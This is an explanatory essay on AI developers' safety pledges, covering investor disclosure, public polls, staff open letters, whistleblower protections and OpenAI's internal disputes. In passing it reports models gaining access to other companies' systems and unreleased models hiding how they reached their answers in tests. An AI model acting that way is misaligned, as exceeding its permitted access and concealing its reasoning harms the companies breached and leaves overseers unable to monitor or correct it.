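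This matters for AI developers because Anthropic warned investors that its models could gain access to other companies' systems, CBS News reports. Its models had already done so three times. Anthropic had disclosed those breaches in July, so an investor would struggle to show that the warning hid them. A company that gave the same warning while concealing a break-in would be in a much weaker position. Securities law therefore gives developers a stronger reason to disclose past incidents than to make precise promises about future safeguards. (Customers have a separate remedy through the FTC.)

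### OpenAI's decision to wait

OpenAI had also filed confidentially for an IPO in June, according to the Los Angeles Times. On 12 September Altman said the IPO would not happen in 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, reports that he told Fortune this was an "ill-advised moment" to go public. BusinessToday's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount* quotes him saying the company had "a lot of stuff to do", including what safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) would require.

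Giving up a share sale can be expensive, so a company that did so for safety would show investors something about its priorities. But OpenAI had other reasons to wait. BusinessToday notes that the New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027, when markets were volatile and SpaceX's shares had dropped sharply. That was before the Hugging Face attack. An autumn IPO would also have required OpenAI to describe the attack, and the risk of being sued over it, in a document that investors could sue over.

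OpenAI continued to raise money privately. Two sources told Reuters in October that it was hurrying to secure investor commitments before Anthropic's IPO, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). One said OpenAI had told investors that its growth had accelerated since it launched Astra. The delay therefore hurt OpenAI less than it would have hurt a company that needed the stock market for funds. It also left the public without an OpenAI prospectus to compare with the company's pledges.

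Altman's statement didn't commit OpenAI to finishing any particular safety work before listing. If OpenAI goes public in 2027, outsiders will have no way to check whether the reason he gave for waiting still applies. He could give them one by naming the work OpenAI must complete first.

### Why share prices reveal little

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, two months after Amodei called for a slowdown. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold them at $83 each in the largest IPO on record, and that they closed at $97.17 on the first day. This demand could equally mean that investors don't mind a cautious company or that they expected Anthropic to keep releasing models at the same rate, as it had since Amodei's essay.

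Many buyers may not have considered safety. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that funds that automatically track a market index would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Another analyst thought that some investors didn't want to miss a rare opportunity. Such purchases would push up the price whatever the company had promised.

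Economists use an event study to isolate the effect of a pledge or a pause on a developer's share price. They estimate how much the price would have moved with the market that day and subtract this from the actual movement. Suppose a developer announces a pause and its shares fall 8% on a day when the market falls 6.4%, as the Nasdaq 100 index of large companies did on 5 November. If the shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, they would have been expected to fall about 7.7% without the pause. The remaining 0.3 percentage points could easily be ordinary daily variation.

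Researchers have few events they can use to measure how share prices respond to pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when they made the White House and Seoul commitments, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, or when both companies paused work in the summer of 2026. Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, but news about their other businesses can hide the effect of a pledge. Google removed its ban on AI weapons on 4 February 2025, the same day that Alphabet published its quarterly results. Alphabet's shares fell sharply the next day, after disappointing cloud revenue and a large increase in planned spending, so the fall is not clear evidence of how investors viewed the ban's removal.

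Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it was delaying its latest model was a better opportunity to measure investors' reaction, because AI is its whole business. But its shares had traded on only six earlier days, far too few to estimate how they normally move with the market. Amodei also published his second essay that day, and OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits, so even a large price movement could have been a response to the prospect of regulation rather than to the delay.

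### Public worry despite the pledges

The public has less information than investors and fewer ways to act on it. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. The four-day online poll of 1,277 adults ended on 20 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 3 percentage points. It also found that 73% thought safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, while 23% thought the opposite.

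The poll took place a week after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. About 69% of respondents knew from the news that leading developers wanted slower progress and more oversight. These calls evidently didn't reassure most people, and they may have alarmed some, since a company that asks for a slowdown is also telling the public that its technology is dangerous. The poll can't separate this effect from the effects of the Hugging Face attack and the recent resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned about human extinction.

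The same poll found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos first asked the question in March. The rise since August could be chance, because if both polls had a margin of error of 3 points, the margin for the difference is about 4 points.

In April 2025, 44% of American adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and by March 2026 the figure was 55% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Most of the leading developers had made several safety pledges by then. The increase doesn't show that people thought the companies had broken those pledges, because the poll question also covers jobs, schools and everything else that AI might affect.

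Reuters and Ipsos polled Americans again immediately after six companies signed the Accord. In that survey, which ended on 5 October, 80% of Democratic and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter government regulation, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Even after the Accord, most voters didn't think companies could be left to regulate themselves. But support for regulation might have been higher without the Accord, and many respondents may never have heard of it. To find out whether pledges weaken support for a law, researchers need to compare people who know about a pledge with otherwise similar people who don't.

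### Do voluntary measures weaken support for a law?

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments of this kind on environmental rules in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). They tested voters, activists and government officials, who often press for regulation. They varied what participants learned about companies' voluntary steps to protect the environment, then measured support for stricter government rules.

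Fairly modest voluntary steps reduced support for regulation among voters, activists and officials, even though activists and officials know more than voters about how companies avoid it. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Nearly all the leading American developers signed the Accord, so it may be more politically useful to them than six separate promises would have been.

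People may be right to lose interest in a law after companies act. Suppose an industry does 100 units of harm, and a law would prevent 80 of them at a cost of 50, for a net benefit of 30. A voluntary programme would prevent 40 at a cost of 5, for a net benefit of 35. Once the programme is working, the law would prevent only another 40 units at an extra cost of 45, so a well-informed voter should oppose it.

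Now suppose the programme actually prevents only 10 units. The law would prevent another 70 at the same extra cost of 45, so its net benefit would still be 25. A voter who believed that the programme prevented 40 would wrongly reject the law. The experiments show that voluntary steps can change people's minds, but whether this does any harm depends on how well companies carry out those steps, and voters have little way of knowing that for AI pledges.

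The results may not carry over fully to AI. Participants read about the voluntary steps shortly before answering, whereas a voter may forget a news report about the Accord within days. Participants also didn't hear the arguments that campaigners and rival politicians would make in a real debate. And environmental harm is usually gradual and measurable, while the AI pledges mostly concern rare disasters, so a year without one is weak evidence that the voluntary measures are working.

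Pollsters could adapt the design to AI by dividing respondents at random into three groups. The first would read nothing about the Accord, the second would read what the companies promised, and the third would also learn that the Accord has no penalties. If support for a law fell in the second group but recovered in the third, the Accord would be reassuring people mainly because they didn't know it had no penalties. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 70% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group, more than Reuters and Ipsos questioned in their whole September poll.

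## How can outsiders judge whether a company agrees with its own pledge?

Six executives signed the Accord for companies that together employ hundreds of thousands of people, and nobody is known to have polled the staff first. Anthropic had about 5,600 employees and OpenAI about 10,500, according to LinkedIn figures from July 2026 reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

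In law, a company agrees to something when an authorized person signs for it. Outsiders need to know more than that to predict whether the company will keep a pledge, because the staff who carry it out can delay it, weaken it or do more than it requires.

### Three accounts of a company's statement

If a pledge expresses a view that leaders and staff already share, employees should say much the same in private as the company says in public, and the company should spend enough to carry out the pledge. When the pledge becomes expensive, people inside should argue about how to keep it, not whether to.

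In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition of groups that want different things and bargain over what the company will do. In their account, the groups seldom settle their disagreements. They accept a policy that each can live with, and the company attends to one goal at a time. At an AI developer, a safety team might want months of testing while a sales team wants a fixed release date, and both could accept a promise of "appropriate" testing. If a pledge is such a bargain, outsiders can expect vague wording on the points that divide the groups. They can also expect the company to give safety more attention after an incident than before a launch, and to change the pledge's text when one group loses influence.

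A pledge may also have little to do with a company's work. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect them, then keep those policies separate from daily work, which is called decoupling. Nils Brunsson added in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that an organisation facing incompatible demands can satisfy one audience with words and another with actions, and that the words can make the contrary actions easier by calming people who would object. This can happen without anyone lying, because the people who write a safety policy may sincerely believe in it while product teams ignore it. If a pledge is decoupled, outsiders should see an impressive policy, few people to carry it out and a reluctance to admit inspectors.

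These predictions overlap, so a single observation rarely shows which explanation is right. Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Decoupling would explain such a small number, but so would a bargain that the safety team lost. Engineers outside the safety teams may also do some of the work.

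In another example, Altman told OpenAI staff at a meeting in September that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two attendees cited in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). He said the same thing in public that week. This is evidence against a crude form of decoupling, in which leaders tell the public one thing and their staff another. It is not evidence against Brunsson's account, because Altman was only talking both times.

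The accounts' predictions differ most when a promise becomes very burdensome. A company with a shared view should keep the promise, and a coalition should renegotiate it. A decoupled company, whose text wasn't constraining anyone, has no need to change it. Anthropic openly rewrote its policy in February, which therefore fits a bargain, or a shared view that had changed, better than decoupling. Different accounts may be right about different promises by the same company.

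### Who is missing from the evidence

Outsiders have six main kinds of evidence about opinion inside a company. The table ranks them by how well they represent the whole staff.

| | Evidence | Who appears in it | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anonymous staff survey | A cross-section, if the sample is random | People who don't answer |
| 2 | Open letter | Supporters willing to sign | Opponents, the undecided, and supporters who were afraid or never saw it |
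| 3 | Leaks | Staff who talk to reporters or write in leaked chats | Contented staff and cautious ones |
| 4 | Political donations | Donors whom campaigns must name | Small donors, non-donors and most foreign staff |
| 5 | Resignations | People who left and explained why | Everyone who stayed, and people who left quietly |
| 6 | Court documents | Executives and people involved in the dispute | Nearly all ordinary staff |

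Court documents would rank first as evidence of what leaders think. Executives usually write emails without expecting a judge to read them, and a court can force a company to hand the emails over. However, the lawyers on each side choose which emails to quote.

Political donations are a poor guide to staff opinion. American campaigns must report the employer of anyone who gives them more than $200, so donations are easy to count by company. But foreign nationals can't donate unless they are permanent residents, and AI developers recruit heavily from abroad. Donors may also be thinking about taxes or immigration rather than AI.

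Leaks can be good evidence of what happened inside a company but poor evidence of how many employees hold an opinion. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources on 24 November. Some said that unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers, and some insiders wanted new training to stop, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A single engineer who saw a model hide its reasoning in a test can report it accurately. But two dozen people are about 0.15% of the two companies' combined staff of 16,000, so some insiders' wish to stop training is almost no evidence of how many colleagues share it.

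Leaked messages have the same problem. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, a colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that the New York Times saw the chat, so the message is probably genuine. But "all" presumably meant the members of the chat, who may have joined because they were already worried.

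### Why staff stay quiet

Outsiders don't hear from some employees because they have signed confidentiality agreements. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies themselves, The Hill reported. Six of them signed anonymously. Developers have good reason to protect trade secrets and model weights, but an employee revealing that a manager skipped a safety test may have to mention the model, the test and the release date, all of which may be confidential.

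Staff also have a financial reason not to criticise their company in public. Developers pay them partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. Suppose a researcher has $3 million in unvested shares and thinks that public criticism would raise the chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points. The criticism would then cost an average of $300,000 in lost shares, before any legal fees. Vested shares also discourage criticism, because their value falls if the company's reputation suffers.

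Employees may also fear for their own reputations. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which 82% of AI workers stayed quiet about safety concerns. "AI workers" could include people who use AI at a bank or a retailer, so the figure isn't an estimate for frontier developers.

Rules that staff don't understand can silence more people than strict ones, because careful employees avoid anything that might break them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed this autumn, made this point in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They have an interest in the dispute, and OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. But the dismissals may make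 colleagues more cautious whichever side is right. Korbak had recently posted that he was happy to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, according to Mowshowitz.

Other employees keep quiet because they think they can achieve more inside the company. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed staff at leading developers for a report to the US State Department. One of the report's authors said in TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* that many of those who shared worries expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly. Public criticism may therefore omit the views of some of the people best placed to know whether a pledge is working.

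### What changed after 2024

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Vox revealed these terms in May 2024. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company told most former employees that it would no longer hold them to the promise. What former staff said or didn't say about OpenAI before then is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of it.

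OpenAI also published a policy on raising concerns that October. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes companies' answers from November 2025. Anthropic and xAI reported that they had policies but hadn't made them public, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, preferred not to answer. The company survey in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) contained 16 questions about whistleblowing, nearly half of the total. Even if a company describes its policy accurately in such a survey, outsiders can't tell from its answers whether staff would trust the policy.

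Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The protection covers only staff whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not help a product engineer who happens to find a problem. An older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities.

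Employees can also report suspected securities fraud to federal regulators, and a company may not use a confidentiality agreement to stop them. Anthropic's staff gained further protection when its shares began trading in November, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders, which could include a false safety claim in the prospectus. In the European Union, whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers throughout the United States was introduced in May 2025 with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to Longterm Wiki, but Congress isn't known to have passed it.

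These laws mainly protect employees who report to governments or managers. An employee who tells a journalist that a company is ignoring its pledge usually has much less protection, even though most outsiders depend on such disclosures.

### What the Pacing letter asks for

The Pacing letter of 28 July 2026 is the largest public expression of opinion by frontier developers' staff. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

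That modest request made the letter easy to sign. In Mowshowitz's view, its drafters gained support by separating preparation from action, using the word "pacing" instead of "pause", and not spelling out the danger of human extinction. People with quite different opinions could therefore sign it, as comments on the letter's website, Pacing the Frontier (2026), show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

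Two of the companies supported the letter almost immediately. Anthropic stated its support and noted that its chief executive had signed. OpenAI was more guarded, writing that the world might have to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work on the tools. Altman said the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore not an independent check on OpenAI's position. An employee there could sign it without contradicting anyone in charge, and some may have signed because senior colleagues did.

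Staff at Google and Meta had less encouragement to sign the petition. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reports that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment. Zuckerberg argued publicly against centralised regulation the same day, but *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, notes that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed. Zhao's signature is better evidence of personal conviction than a signature from Anthropic, where the chief executive had also signed. It also shows that Meta's leaders disagreed with one another.

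Staff can also write letters asking their own employers to act. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they argued the government's pressure could work only "if none of us know where the others stand". Signing that letter probably took more courage, since it could have put employees in open conflict with their managers. Even when outsiders can learn little from a letter about total support, employees can learn from it that others share their views.

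### How many employees support it?

akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the signature list on the first day. It had 1,134 names, of which 267, or 24%, were hidden from the public. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The table uses slightly later counts, which Andrew Trask compared with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatories |
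|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because the 199 signatories seem to include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, but the headcount covers only DeepMind. Korbak and colleagues later put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394, which would be 3.8% of the July headcount.

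By the autumn, 1,386 people had signed the letter. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, guessed that this was about 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. That would mean a total of 14,000 to 17,000 employees, far fewer than the 26,000 in the table, so she may have been thinking mainly of technical staff. By Trask's headcount, which leaves out Meta and several smaller companies, 1,386 would be about 5%.

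Suppose Wang is right and 9% of staff signed the letter. If only supporters sign, the share of staff who support the letter is 9% divided by the probability that a supporter signs.

| Supporters who sign | Share of staff who support the letter |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 18% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 100% | 9% |

A letter signed by 9% of staff has the support of 30% if three in ten supporters signed it, and 90% if only one in ten did. Both are plausible, because many employees ignore petitions they agree with and some never see them. So outsiders can't tell from the letter alone whether a minority or a majority of staff support it.

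Support could also be lower than the table suggests, because some people may sign to please a manager. If 30% of supporters and 5% of everyone else signed, for a total of 9% of staff, then only 16% of staff would support the letter (0.16 × 30% + 0.84 × 5% = 9%).

A higher share of signers at one company doesn't necessarily mean more of its staff support the letter. The share of staff who signed was three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, but support would have been about 49% at both companies if 20% of supporters signed at Anthropic and 6.7% did at OpenAI. Supporters may have been more willing to sign at Anthropic, where the chief executive's name was near the top of the list.

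### What surveys could add

A good survey would show how many employees agree with a pledge without waiting for them to come forward, but no developer is known to have published one about its own commitments. For the best-known survey that included developers' staff, Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from leading developers, universities and civil society in 2023, and 51 answered. *Coordinated Pausing* reports that 98% of respondents agreed that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that developers should pause development if they found "sufficiently dangerous" ones.

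Those answers are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers chose people for their expertise, so the sample didn't represent ordinary staff even then. They also didn't ask whether a company should pause while its rivals carried on, the question on which Anthropic later changed its policy. People can agree that a company should pause when the danger is sufficient and still disagree about almost every actual case.

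The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is running a newer survey. It has invited staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI to describe anonymously how their companies handle risk and how employees raise concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results are known as of early December. It has promised not to compare or rank the companies. This may make staff more willing to answer, but outsiders won't learn which company's staff trust their employer most. Employees with a complaint may also be more likely than others to answer a survey from an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

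A developer could let an embedded evaluator survey a random sample of its staff. If the evaluator sampled 400 people and all of them replied, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. If only 60% replied and half of them supported the pledge, support in the whole sample could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply.

An evaluator could ask employees whether they know what the company has promised, whether they support it and whether they expect the company to keep the promise when that becomes expensive. If the pledge expressed a shared view, most staff would answer yes to all three. If it was a compromise between groups inside the company, the answers would probably differ sharply between departments. If it had little connection to the company's actual work, many of the people supposed to carry it out wouldn't know what it required.

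## What do the disputes at OpenAI show?

The public has seen more of OpenAI's internal disputes than of any other frontier developer's, partly because a lawsuit by Elon Musk put executives' private messages into court records. This doesn't prove that OpenAI is more divided than its rivals, whose staff may disagree just as strongly in private.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned five days later after pressure from employees and investors, according to Fortune (2025). In *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, Goldman (2024) described the company at that moment as a model of unity, because hundreds of employees and managers had threatened to quit unless Altman came back.

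Those employees may not have been endorsing Altman's approach to safety. A senior employee told Semafor that staff kept hearing the dispute was not about AI safety, but that nobody had told them what it was about. Their jobs and the value of their shares also depended on the company surviving. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman, signed the letter threatening to quit.

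Altman had encouraged such a letter. Late on 19 November he texted Mira Murati, the board's interim chief executive, that staff needed "a petition of everyone saying they will quit", according to court records in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*. Earlier that evening he had asked her whether the team should send the board a letter, so employees may already have been planning one.

Later accounts suggest that safety did play a part, largely through doubts about whether the board could trust Altman. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. Sutskever reportedly told three directors that Altman shouldn't "have the finger on the button" for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). The board had also learned that Altman had not been open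 with it about several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote during the crisis that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds" with Altman over various issues, according to Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026).

People who cared equally about OpenAI's safety promises could have taken opposite sides over Altman's firing. A director who doubted that Altman would tell the board about a broken promise might have wanted him gone, while an employee might have wanted him back because nobody could keep the promises if the company fell apart.

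### The promise of computing power

In July 2023, the same month it made the White House commitments, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team set up to do this research, called Superalignment. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share.

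The promise was smaller than it sounded because the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units. OpenAI then owed the team 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly. If the company used 200 units in 2024, the team's 5 units would be 2.5% of that year's total, while someone who remembered only the 20% figure would have expected 40 units.

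The four-year period also made a breach difficult to prove, because OpenAI could say that it would provide more later. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months. It could still argue that other safety researchers used the computing power, but it never published figures that would let outsiders check. According to Fortune, the team did not get the computing power OpenAI had led it to expect.

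Leike resigned that month. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He found it hard to leave because he considered the team's work urgent, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*.

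Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They did not defend putting products before safety. The two sides disagreed about what the company was doing, and outsiders could not tell which was right because they had no accounts of its computing power.

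Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers had left by August 2024, including the co-founder John Schulman. Not all of these departures were protests against OpenAI's leaders. Schulman moved to Anthropic, as Leike had, but wrote that a lack of support for safety research was not his reason for leaving.

### The president's political donations

In 2026 staff challenged OpenAI's leaders over politics. Brockman and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates). The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). It says it supports a national framework for regulating AI.

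At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future. One of the employees described the meeting to the news site Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, OpenAI published a statement that no outside political group represented its views. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) added that the company had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility" into its operations.

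*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had shown employees a preview of the statement that day, so staff were evidently one of its intended audiences. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, publicly welcomed the statement and said he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, pointed out that employees could now show the statement to congressional staff. Anyone who claimed that the group spoke for OpenAI would then have to explain why OpenAI denied it.

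The statement did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the group, or that Nathan Leamer, who runs its affiliate Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. Leamer later said that the "corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt with the group's two leaders rather than him. Leading the Future and OpenAI both deny that the company provided any money, and OpenAI says that Lehane has no current involvement.

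Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman. If so, his comment would support the company's claim about its own money but undermine its attempt to separate itself from Brockman, because even an ally of the group hadn't distinguished between them. Federal filings list the Brockmans as the donors, but they can't show how much informal influence OpenAI had.

Seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports stricter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. The total is good evidence of how strongly one employee felt, but the seven donors make up less than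 0.1% of the company's staff.

Donations to candidates are slightly better evidence of wider support. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to three candidates, including Alex Bores, who co-authored New York's RAISE Act. Federal law limits how much one person can give a candidate, so this money can't have come mainly from one wealthy engineer.

### Did staff make Brockman change his mind?

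Leading the Future had expected another $25 million from the Brockmans in early 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June, ten days after OpenAI's statement, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". He wrote that he felt terrible that the group kept reflecting on the company and had become a distraction for staff. The New York Times obtained the message and published the story on 30 September, the day after Brockman signed the Accord for OpenAI.

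Brockman's message is fairly strong evidence that discontent inside the company affected him, because he mentioned it in private and had little reason to invent it. Guardrails Alliance also credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, although it has an interest in claiming a victory. But staff pressure in May can't explain the whole delay, because Leading the Future had said in February that the money would arrive by the end of March, and it did not. Brockman may already have had doubts, or may have heard complaints before the meeting with Lehane.

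Employees probably had much more influence by complaining than by donating. If their pressure raised the chance of Brockman's withdrawal by even 1 percentage point, it reduced Leading the Future's expected funding by $250,000, more than the seven employees gave to its rival.

Brockman gave no sign that he had changed his mind about regulation. He wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation" and said in May 2026 that he didn't agree with all of the group's spending. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accused unnamed industry leaders of giving "lip service" to regulation while funding a group that fought regulation's supporters.

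Brockman could sign the Accord and support Leading the Future without contradicting himself, because the Accord is voluntary and the group opposes laws it considers too restrictive. Outsiders can't tell from his signature whether he would accept a strict law. The $25 million he and his wife gave in 2025 is better evidence of his priorities at that time, because it was a large sum and he didn't have to give it, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI's other leaders thought.

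OpenAI moved closer to the critics' position. It had disappointed some employees by supporting an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. It then withdrew that support and endorsed Senate Bill 315, the state's law requiring safety audits. Build American AI soon endorsed the same law. Transformer's timeline is consistent with staff having influenced OpenAI, but lawmakers and the public were also pushing for tougher rules.

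### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases and had coined the term "pacing", which the Pacing letter adopted.

OpenAI began an investigation after The Information published an article in September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected three safety researchers of revealing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used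 disappearing messages on Signal, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a later Journal article. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

The three responded on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. The table compares their account with OpenAI's. It draws on the letter by Korbak and colleagues, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), and an NPR report in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

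| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Evidence that could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | For speaking out or working with outside safety groups; the stated reasons were a pretext | They broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once | The investigation's findings and the policies in force at the time |
| Did they share too much with outsiders? | Contact with outsiders was part of their jobs, and they weren't the source of The Information's article | They mishandled sensitive information, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator | The messages, if copies survive |
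| What about an executive's email? | Wang had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal and reported opening a sensitive message by accident | It has given no detailed public account | Access logs and Wang's requests to the IT department |
| Does the September promise on evaluators stand? | They feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to limit outside access | Yes | The access that evaluators receive |

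OpenAI has not publicly said what information the researchers mishandled. Joshua Achiam, who left the company in July, argued that this is the crucial detail. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he didn't think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret, but he wanted to know what information could justify such a damaging step. Telling an evaluator how to interpret an incident log is very different from giving away the design of an unreleased model.

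The disappearing messages don't settle whether the researchers leaked secrets. People who care about security often use them for ordinary conversations, but someone leaking a secret would also have reason to use them. If nobody kept copies, neither the researchers nor OpenAI can use the messages to support their case.

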